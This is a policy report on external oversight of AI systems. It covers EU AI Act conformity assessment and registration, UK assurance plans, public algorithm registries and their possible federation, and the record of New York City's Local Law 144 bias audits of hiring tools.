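Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures that product laws set for AI in machinery, medical devices and other regulated products. They found that many do not require an audit or surveillance of the manufacturer's quality system. The Omnibus, adopted after they finished their analysis, appears to close much of that gap by adding an assessment of the quality system and Annex VII's rules on surveillance.

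Their other criticism still applies. The product route covers only products that already need a third-party assessment, so it can miss a previously low-risk product that AI has made more dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices don't need this assessment, including some in classes that normally do, so AI in them can fall outside the category.

A high-risk system doesn't always need an outside check. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that a manufacturer can still assess its own product if the product law allows this for companies that apply harmonised standards. Those standards must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

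### How many certifiers and standards are there?

Few certifiers have announced that they are ready. The testing company DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, with approval from the Dutch Accreditation Council to assess biometric systems. BSI (2026) announced on 24 March that the same council had given it temporary accreditation for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by biometric traits.

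Accreditation alone doesn't make either company a notified body. Article 30 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), requires national authorities to notify the Commission and the other member states of each body that meets the requirements. Article 35, reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024), requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and their permitted activities. This list, not certifiers' press releases, shows how many bodies can issue Annex VII certificates.

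National governments contributed to the slow start. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. To avoid a gap in assessing AI in regulated products, the Omnibus lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess these systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

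Harmonised standards are also late. The European standards organisations released the first major draft, on quality management, for public comment only in October 2025. Without these standards, biometrics providers must be assessed by a notified body, but that body has no agreed technical benchmark to use. Two competent bodies could therefore interpret the Act's general requirements differently.

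### Britain's plan for the profession

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the British government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the companies that employ them. It preferred to start with professionals because standards for methods and companies were less mature.

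In its roadmap, the UK government planned to bring together a consortium of professional and standards organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurance professionals need, and work out what information companies should give them. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It had earlier counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, of which only 84 specialised in it.

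A professional register could help the hospital rule out an unqualified auditor, and a professional body could discipline a dishonest one. But two qualified auditors might test the ranking tool differently and reach different conclusions. The plan is also voluntary, so vendors could still hire people who aren't on the register.

### A prototype for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a common procedure that such professionals might use. They call it "assurance" rather than "audit" because it covers how the system was built as well as how it performs, and aims to help its developers improve it. By "third party" they mean anyone outside the team responsible for the system, which is looser than the usual definition because it could include an employee from another department.

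The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring after launch. The assessor interviews these people with a prepared set of questions and collects data, code, models and documents.

The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate each aspect of the system twice, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one rating covers whether the team considered how the system would fit into existing work, and the other covers whether it does. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades: inadequate access for an evaluation, below baseline expectations, meeting the baseline, or meeting best practice. It also recommends improvements, which the assessor can follow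 up on at the next visit.

The researchers tried this on two systems. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that business leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including an end-user who wanted concrete information about the model's effects but had no way to get it.

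Six experts in auditing, assurance or governance also evaluated the procedure. Most considered it comprehensive and usable, although one found it too high-level and some worried that assessors would reach inconsistent judgements. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

These tests suggest that structured interviews can uncover problems that a test of the model alone would miss. They provide little evidence on whether different assessors would give the same grade, or whether systems improve afterwards. The researchers applied their own procedure and used the first system to help design the scoring guide. They didn't collect model performance records or other evidence of outcomes from either system, and they didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and propose long-term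 studies that compare teams using the procedure with teams that don't.

### Is it too early to make outside checks compulsory?

*Enhancing AI Accountability*, by the software industry's trade association BSA, argues that governments should not require third-party AI audits until international standards exist, but accepts that companies may choose to have them. BSA compares AI auditing with American financial auditing, where an oversight board sets rules for auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines violators. AI auditing has no equivalent, and BSA expects few auditors to understand complex systems at first. It also warns that outside audits could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that small companies may struggle to pay for them. BSA prefers internal impact assessments, which regulators could request during an investigation.

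BSA's members would have to undergo these audits, but the concern about the lack of standards also has support outside the industry. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which BSA quotes, recommended independent audits for high-risk uses but found internal evaluations "more mature and robust" at the time. The delays in Europe support the same concern.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since BSA made its case, when ISO/IEC 42006 was only a draft. The published version gives accreditation bodies specific requirements to check when they assess AI certifiers. However, it covers management systems, so it gives little guidance on how a certifier should test a hospital's ranking tool.

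Faveri and Auld, who reviewed audits in biofuels, food safety and data privacy, argue that early audits may be needed as much to create transparency as to enforce rules, because companies know far more about their AI systems than regulators do. The review also found that regulators can help raise audit standards over time by overseeing both the auditors and the market in which they compete. Faveri and Auld don't endorse compulsory audits outright, and they warn governments not to assume that enough competent auditors exist.

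The case for starting before people agree on a standard is stronger for audits than for certificates. An auditor can publish useful findings about error rates before anyone agrees on an acceptable level, and the findings may help people agree on one. A hospital would learn little from a certificate issued at that stage, because it wouldn't be clear what the certified tool had passed. The case for early audits also depends on publishing the results, since a confidential report does nothing for public transparency.

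Article 43 of the AI Act allows the Commission to expand third-party certification gradually, by applying all or part of Annex VII to the seven areas where providers now check their own systems. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal checks prevent harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

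## What do public registries do, and can they be federated?

Governments set up public registries mainly so that people can find out that a system exists. Certificates and audit reports are little use to people who don't know about the system. For example, a patient who misses out on a home visit has no reason to ask about a ranking tool that the hospital never mentioned.

A registry can list systems, audits or auditors. A registry of systems shows which tools an organisation uses. A registry of audits would show whether anyone has checked those tools and what they found. A registry of auditors shows who is qualified to do the checking. The EU's public list of notified bodies is a registry of auditors, and California lawmakers have considered a similar idea. Registries of audits are harder to find. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires employers to post audit summaries on their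 own websites, but no central repository collects them.

Most working registries list systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

### What an entry contains

The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems has no public entries yet, but the law specifies its fields. The table applies the fields listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* to the hospital's ranking tool, assuming that the tool is high-risk and the hospital is public.

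| Field | Who supplies it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's name and contact details | Vendor | Proof of identity at sign-up |
| Trade name and a reference that identifies the tool | Vendor | Vendor's word |
| Intended purpose, and a short description of the data and operating logic | Vendor | Vendor's word |
| Status (for example, in service or recalled) and the EU countries where it is available | Vendor | Vendor's word |
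| Certificate number, expiry date and copy | Vendor | A notified body's assessment, but this tool doesn't need one, so the field is empty |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Vendor | Vendor's own internal check |
| Hospital's contact details and a link to the vendor's entry | Hospital | Hospital's word |
| Summaries of the assessments of effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Hospital | Hospital's own assessments |

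The vendor and the hospital enter this information themselves under the European Commission's *Article 71*, which does not provide for checking it before publication. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on what appears to be a test version of the database, describes the proof of identity. An authority could investigate a false entry later, but the entry has no field to show whether one has.

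The registry also has no field for error rates or audit findings. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, so a determined patient might find a figure there, but it would be the vendor's own. The patient would at least learn that the tool exists, what it is for and whom to contact.

### Who has to register in the EU database?

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers of Annex III systems to register before they sell them, and public authorities to register before they use them. Private deployers have no such duty, so if a private hospital uses the ranking tool, the patient can find the vendor's entry but can't learn from the database that this hospital uses it. The database excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

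Providers of AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic, register with national authorities rather than in the EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, each national authority can read only its own country's part of that section.

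Restricted entries also leave out the description of the data and operating logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and both impact assessment summaries. An official with access could see that a police force uses a face recognition system, but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a notified body had approved it.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed ending providers' duty to register Annex III systems that they consider exempt because the systems pose no significant risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. The briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council then restored the duty.

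However, the final law requires less information about these systems. An annotated copy of *Annex VIII* shows two deleted fields, one for a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and one for the countries where the system is available. The provider must still state which legal condition for exemption it relies on, for example that the system only does a preparatory task. Authorities can ask for its full reasoning. A journalist could count how many providers claim each exemption but couldn't judge from the database whether the claims are justified. Providers of exempted police and migration systems don't have to state the condition.

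#### When registration starts

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties but not the Article 49 duty to register, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But the Commission doesn't expect to open the database until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's (2026) Euractiv article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. The rules that define a high-risk system also don't apply until December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to register yet.

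The database will probably also be incomplete when it opens, because the Omnibus's exemption for systems already on the market covers registration too.

### How complete are working registries?

Registries elsewhere have been running for several years. They differ in whether anyone has to register and which systems count.

| Registry | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register, since 2022 | Voluntary | Algorithms in public bodies |
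| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021 | Government policy, mandatory for central departments since 2024 | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly |
| US federal AI inventories, under an executive order of December 2020 | Also required by statute since 2022 | Uses of AI in federal agencies, with exemptions for defence and intelligence |
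| New York City's list of agency tools, under an executive order of 2019 | Now required yearly by city law | Tools that support agencies' decisions and materially affect the public |
| China's algorithm filings, announced in 2021 | Binding rules | Algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and those that generate content |

More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, according to a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen that Peljto and colleagues summarise. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight authorities and civil society groups found the published information of limited use.

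Compulsory registration hasn't guaranteed complete lists. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Both registries have grown since these counts.

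City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools when the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, released his findings in August 2026. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A city spokesperson pointed out that the March 2026 list had a record number of tools. The city also had no formal process for public complaints about AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to provide one. The office was due by June, and in the summer City Hall told City & State only that it had budgeted for six positions.

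The growing list and the comptroller's criticism are compatible. A record number of entries could mean that agencies are reporting more thoroughly, using more tools, or both. To measure the list's completeness, someone has to find missing systems independently, perhaps by comparing it with purchasing records.

China's filings differ from the others because they cover private companies. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Model Registries* that developers must submit their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. They describe the purpose as managing AI's effects on public opinion and preventing social disruption. Even with excellent compliance, such a registry could be little help to a patient with a complaint about a hospital's ranking, because neither its purpose nor its coverage has much to do with such decisions.

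Organisations can comply with a registry's rules and still leave out the systems that matter most. Cath and Jansen argued in 2022 that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

### The German registers

Germany has no national register, but at least five federal and state initiatives publish information about AI. Peljto and colleagues examined the two main ones, both of which are voluntary. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), or MaKI, covers public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), or PLS, listed 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry.

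The researchers assessed the two platforms against a 2025 proposal for a national register by Lorenz, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They turned the proposal's goals into checklists and, using only what any visitor could see, marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to check from outside.

MaKI's basic information was good, such as what a system is for and who runs it, and its fields largely match those of the EU database. But the field for data protection impact assessments was empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. MaKI gave some systems a risk category but no details of how it was assessed. PLS published no risk information. Neither platform let visitors comment on a particular entry, and the researchers couldn't establish how often the operators update entries or who reviews them. The researchers found no systems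 from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

It is also unclear how many of MaKI's systems are in use. MaKI opened in January 2025 with 46 systems. For May 2026, the study puts the number in use at 115 out of 320 in one place and at two-thirds of all entries in another.

The checklist shares any blind spots in Lorenz's proposal and counts every item equally, so a missing logo matters as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. The researchers acknowledge this and discuss the important gaps separately. They also didn't interview the people who run or use the platforms, which they recommend for future work. The empty fields are still solid evidence because anyone can look them up, and they show that even a good template may be left incomplete.

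### How would a federated registry work?

Suppose hospitals in Hamburg and Rotterdam use the same ranking tool, and an auditor in Rotterdam finds that it underestimates the needs of patients who recently changed doctors. The Hamburg hospital should be able to find that result. If the registries are separate, its staff would have to know that the Dutch registry exists, search it in Dutch and recognise the product under whatever name the Rotterdam hospital used.

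#### Common fields

Federated registries need a core set of fields that mean the same thing in every registry. The Dutch standard has one free-text field for both training data and the data the system uses in operation. The shared standard of Eurocities, a network of European cities, requires a separate field for each. A researcher looking for every tool trained on old hospital records could search the training-data field in Eurocities entries, but would have to read the Dutch entries one by one.

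The registries also have to agree on what counts as a system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude, for example, linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods. If the ranking tool used one of these methods, Rotterdam could list it in a register of algorithms while Hamburg left it out of a register of AI. A joint search would then wrongly suggest that Hamburg doesn't use the tool.

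#### Stable identifiers

On the German platforms, the same application sometimes appears under different names or with conflicting descriptions. A permanent number for each product would let a search engine match the entries. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a database of unique identifiers for medical devices, which records product names, models and versions to track each device throughout its life.

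The EU database would partly do this, because a public hospital's entry has to link to the vendor's. The identifier also needs a version number for audit findings, because if the Rotterdam auditor tested version 2 and Hamburg uses version 3, the fault may already be gone.

#### Version history

Lorenz proposes that a register should time-stamp and keep every version of an entry, showing both when something changed in the world and when the register recorded it. Database specialists call this bitemporal history. Suppose the hospital switches to version 3 on 1 March but updates its entry on 10 April. A patient who was refused a home visit on 15 March needs to know that version 3 produced the ranking, even though the public entry still showed version 2. If the register overwrites old entries, nobody can reconstruct this history.

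#### Local control

In a federation, each authority decides what its own law requires, collects the entries and corrects mistakes. A shared index only copies or links to those entries. This makes it easier for an authority to add local requirements, such as an extra field for a city's complaints office, without asking every other member to change. However, gaps in any member's records also leave gaps in the index, and users need to be able to tell which authorities are missing.

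The EU database is mostly centralised. Providers and public authorities enter their information directly, and the Commission controls the database. The national registers for critical infrastructure are separate, and Article 49 doesn't require a joint search. National authorities that can see only their own country's part of the restricted section can't use it to trace a police system across borders, which a federation would make possible.

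#### Conflicting and confidential entries

The vendor's entry might describe the ranking as advice for nurses while the hospital's describes it as the basis for allocating places. If the index kept only one description, it would hide a discrepancy that an auditor would want to investigate. It would be better to show both descriptions, with their authors and dates, and to name an authority that can demand a correction.

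For each confidential system, the index could publish only the responsible authority and the legal reason for secrecy. People would then know how many systems each authority withholds, though even this may reveal too much about some police work. Members would also have to agree not to publish details that another member has restricted, or the most cautious authorities are unlikely to join.

#### What exists so far

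The Eurocities standard, which nine cities helped to develop, comes closest to a federation. It distinguishes seven stages of a system's life, from planned to retired, and includes an optional field for bias in the data. But taking part is voluntary, and because the fields are free text, two cities' entries can be complete and still hard to compare. Scotland's register runs on the same technical platform as the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, which would make it easier to connect them. Peljto and colleagues found no documented automatic link from either German platform to the future EU database.

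These arrangements share fields or software, but none is known to combine joint search with common identifiers, version history and rules for handling conflicts, so full federation is still a proposal.

### Should governments register AI models?

The same hospital tool could run on a general-purpose model that thousands of other products also use. Registries of public-sector systems may never list that model. McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments keep a separate registry of frontier AI models and require developers to register their models before release.

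An entry would cover the developer, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used in training, and whether the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are openly available. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer would also report its security measures, the results of its evaluations and how it monitors the model after release. The developer would update the entry or confirm that it was still correct twice a year.

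The argument for registries rests largely on comparisons with other industries. In the EU, companies must register and provide safety data for chemicals that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The United States keeps registries of food facilities, medical devices and products containing nuclear material. Governments that know which models exist can contact the right company after an incident, check compliance with existing law and write narrower rules, instead of depending on what developers volunteer.

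McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be separate from licensing because standards for AI safety are still immature. Developers would have to report a model but wouldn't need permission to release it. To keep the burden low, developers could register related models as a family, and countries could recognise each other's registrations. Governments would enforce registration with fines based on turnover and by requiring businesses to check that the frontier models they use are registered.

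Deciding which models to include is hard. The proposal suggests a threshold just above the most capable models of September 2024, using size, computing power and amount of training data as proxies for risk. Those models are now several generations old, and developers can get the same abilities from less computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore either include many ordinary models or, if governments raised it, miss small models with dangerous abilities. Under the proposal, specialised models in fields such as biotechnology may also need to register even if they are below the general thresholds.

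A registry of this kind would also mainly serve governments. Details of training methods are trade secrets, and some could help other people build dangerous models, so McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping the registry "pragmatically confidential and secure". A patient who wants to know why a hospital's tool ranked them low would probably gain little directly from such a registry.

The United States briefly had a narrower version. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No model had reached that threshold by September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

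### Do unverified entries give false comfort?

Cath and Jansen warn that registers can become "ethics theater", a display of responsibility with little substance. The organisation that uses a system usually writes the entry and chooses what to disclose. A patient who finds the hospital's tool in an official database, with a description and a summary of an impact assessment, may reasonably assume that an official has checked it. If nobody has, the entry may make the patient less likely to ask questions.

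There is good evidence that registry entries are often thin and lists incomplete, but much less evidence on how registries affect readers. The studies of the Dutch and German registers didn't measure whether people trust a system more after finding it in a register. The worry that they do is plausible, particularly when a registry has an official name and doesn't visibly distinguish checked from unchecked information.

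Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch study also found that registration can be useful even if nobody reads the entries. To fill in an entry, civil servants had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that registers work better as internal management tools than as a way for the public to hold organisations to account. In that respect an unverified registry resembles an internal audit, except that outsiders can see and challenge some of the answers.

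Registries could reduce the risk of false reassurance without auditing systems themselves. They could label each statement as the provider's own, or name the outside body that checked it and the version of the system it examined. They could also require organisations to explain empty fields, as a 2025 survey of 34 registers in the EU recommends. The hospital's entry would then clearly show that there had been no independent audit.

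## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required third-party audits of many automated hiring tools since July 2023, and employers must publish the results. The law doesn't provide a certificate for tools that do well. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law therefore offers an unusually long record of how employers, auditors and a regulator behave when audits are compulsory.

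### Which tools does the law cover?

The law applies to tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

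Two department stores can use the same software to score CVs and only one of them may have to audit it, because the requirement depends on how each store uses the scores. A store needs an audit if it automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, but not if its recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience and never let it overrule their own conclusions.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it independently audited within the past year and must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but as Wright and colleagues point out, the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

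The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, mainly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. An independent auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool's success, but doesn't need a licence or accreditation.

Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the maximum total fine is unclear.

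### How does the impact ratio work?

The auditor has to compare the tool's results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the store, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores candidates without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

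Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. A lower ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a higher one doesn't rule it out.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The store could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it might break other laws on discrimination. The city relied on publicity, hoping that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would demand better ones.

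Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave those who don't out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, developed a way to show how much this could affect the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, and another *x* applicants didn't state their sex, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The table shows what happens if 20 more people apply to the store without stating their sex.

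| Assumption about the 20 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a normal audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All are women and none advance | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All are women and all advance | 60/120 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

The published 0.8 is therefore consistent with a clear disadvantage or with none, even though the store knows the sex of 200 of its 220 applicants. Both extremes are unlikely. The method also keeps the men's rate at 0.5, so it illustrates the uncertainty without setting strict limits.

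### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

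The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

These numbers are consistent with widespread lawbreaking but don't prove it. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

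#### The definition

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examines how the definition came to leave so much room for interpretation, using 46 public comments from January 2023 on the final draft of the city's rules. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to delete "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. *Code & conduct* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute policy paper based on the same research, reports that an early version of the law would have made vendors responsible for audits.

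Some of the researchers had submitted comments, so they were not neutral. Several auditors they interviewed also called the definition too loose, but auditors would gain customers from a broader one. The survey replies are better evidence of the problem because they come from employers, even though 26 is a small number and the employers had an obvious reason to say they were exempt.

#### The legal risk of publishing

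Even when an employer gets an audit, its lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing the results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant who sues, or draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines.

Some employers seem to have followed such advice. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, for reasons that are not public.

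The published figures also look suspiciously good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate that rule. The employers that publish may be the ones with good results, in which case the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is.

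#### Finding and reading the reports

Even the employers that posted audits often did little to help applicants. Some put the audit in a website footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among unrelated legal notices. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer explaining why the law didn't apply. None of the reports explained the results well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the results couldn't compare them with those of human recruiters, because the law doesn't require employers to publish those figures.

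### What did auditors have to work with?

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They recruited participants partly through personal contacts and recommendations, and some auditors declined to take part, so the interviews can show what kinds of problems occurred but not how common they were.

The biggest practical problem was that employers needed the audits but vendors often had the data. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets and sensitive personal information, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented employers from sharing the data they had. One auditor described having to be "aggressive with the vendor" to get the records needed.

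The city also gave little guidance on which records to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". No interviewee admitted to doing this, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell if someone had.

When employers hadn't recorded race or sex, some auditors guessed them from applicants' names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. An audit based on that assumption doesn't measure how the tool treats women.

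Some employers had their own staff do early audits, arguing that another department was independent enough. These would be internal audits, regardless of how the employers described them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. In the department store, the software might recommend men and women equally often while recruiters ignore more of its recommendations for women. An audit of the software alone would miss this.

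### What did the published audits contain?

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. One report can contain several audits because it can cover several tools or jobs. They found reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so applicants could no longer see whether the results had changed.

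Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The 53% is compatible with the tiny share of low ratios in the earlier study, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios and counts if even one is low. Low ratios can also arise by chance in small groups, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

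#### Missing people

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. In several, the people with missing data far outnumbered those in the calculation. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounding method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. For many of the published ratios, then, whether the true value was below 0.8 depends on what is assumed about the missing applicants.

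The city also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results. Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason.

#### Invented and borrowed data

The rules allow an auditor to use test data if the employer's records are too few for a statistically significant result. About 16% of the reports used test data. The summary must explain how the auditor obtained the data, but the rules don't require the data to resemble real applicants. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce candidates' scores, so the ratios they calculated don't measure how the tool treats people. One set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

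Employers that use the same tool may also pool their real data for an audit. Gerchick and colleagues believe that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same analyses of software from the vendor HireVue. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the result concerns JetBlue.

#### The wrong threshold

For tools that give scores, the law's metric may be a poor measure of who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of the store's 100 male applicants and 50 of its 100 female applicants score above the median. The women's impact ratio is then 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the store interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's. An auditor could publish only the ratio of 1 and still follow the rules.

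Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Dividing by the highest rate can't produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained one, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Some companies nevertheless presented the results as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed.

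### How did the city enforce the law?

The department was poorly prepared for the job. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this. The department took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints.

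A low number of complaints is not reassuring if people do not know about the tools or cannot easily complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The audit, Report 2024-N-6, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state's auditors called 311, the city's information hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

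The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could call on experts in the city's technology office, but it hardly used either.

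The gap between one and 17 shows that the department's review was weak, although nobody has established that all 17 were violations. Neither number covers employers that published no audits, because the department took its 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The few enforcement actions that the Comptroller found lacked detail, and the department hadn't checked whether the employers fixed the problems.

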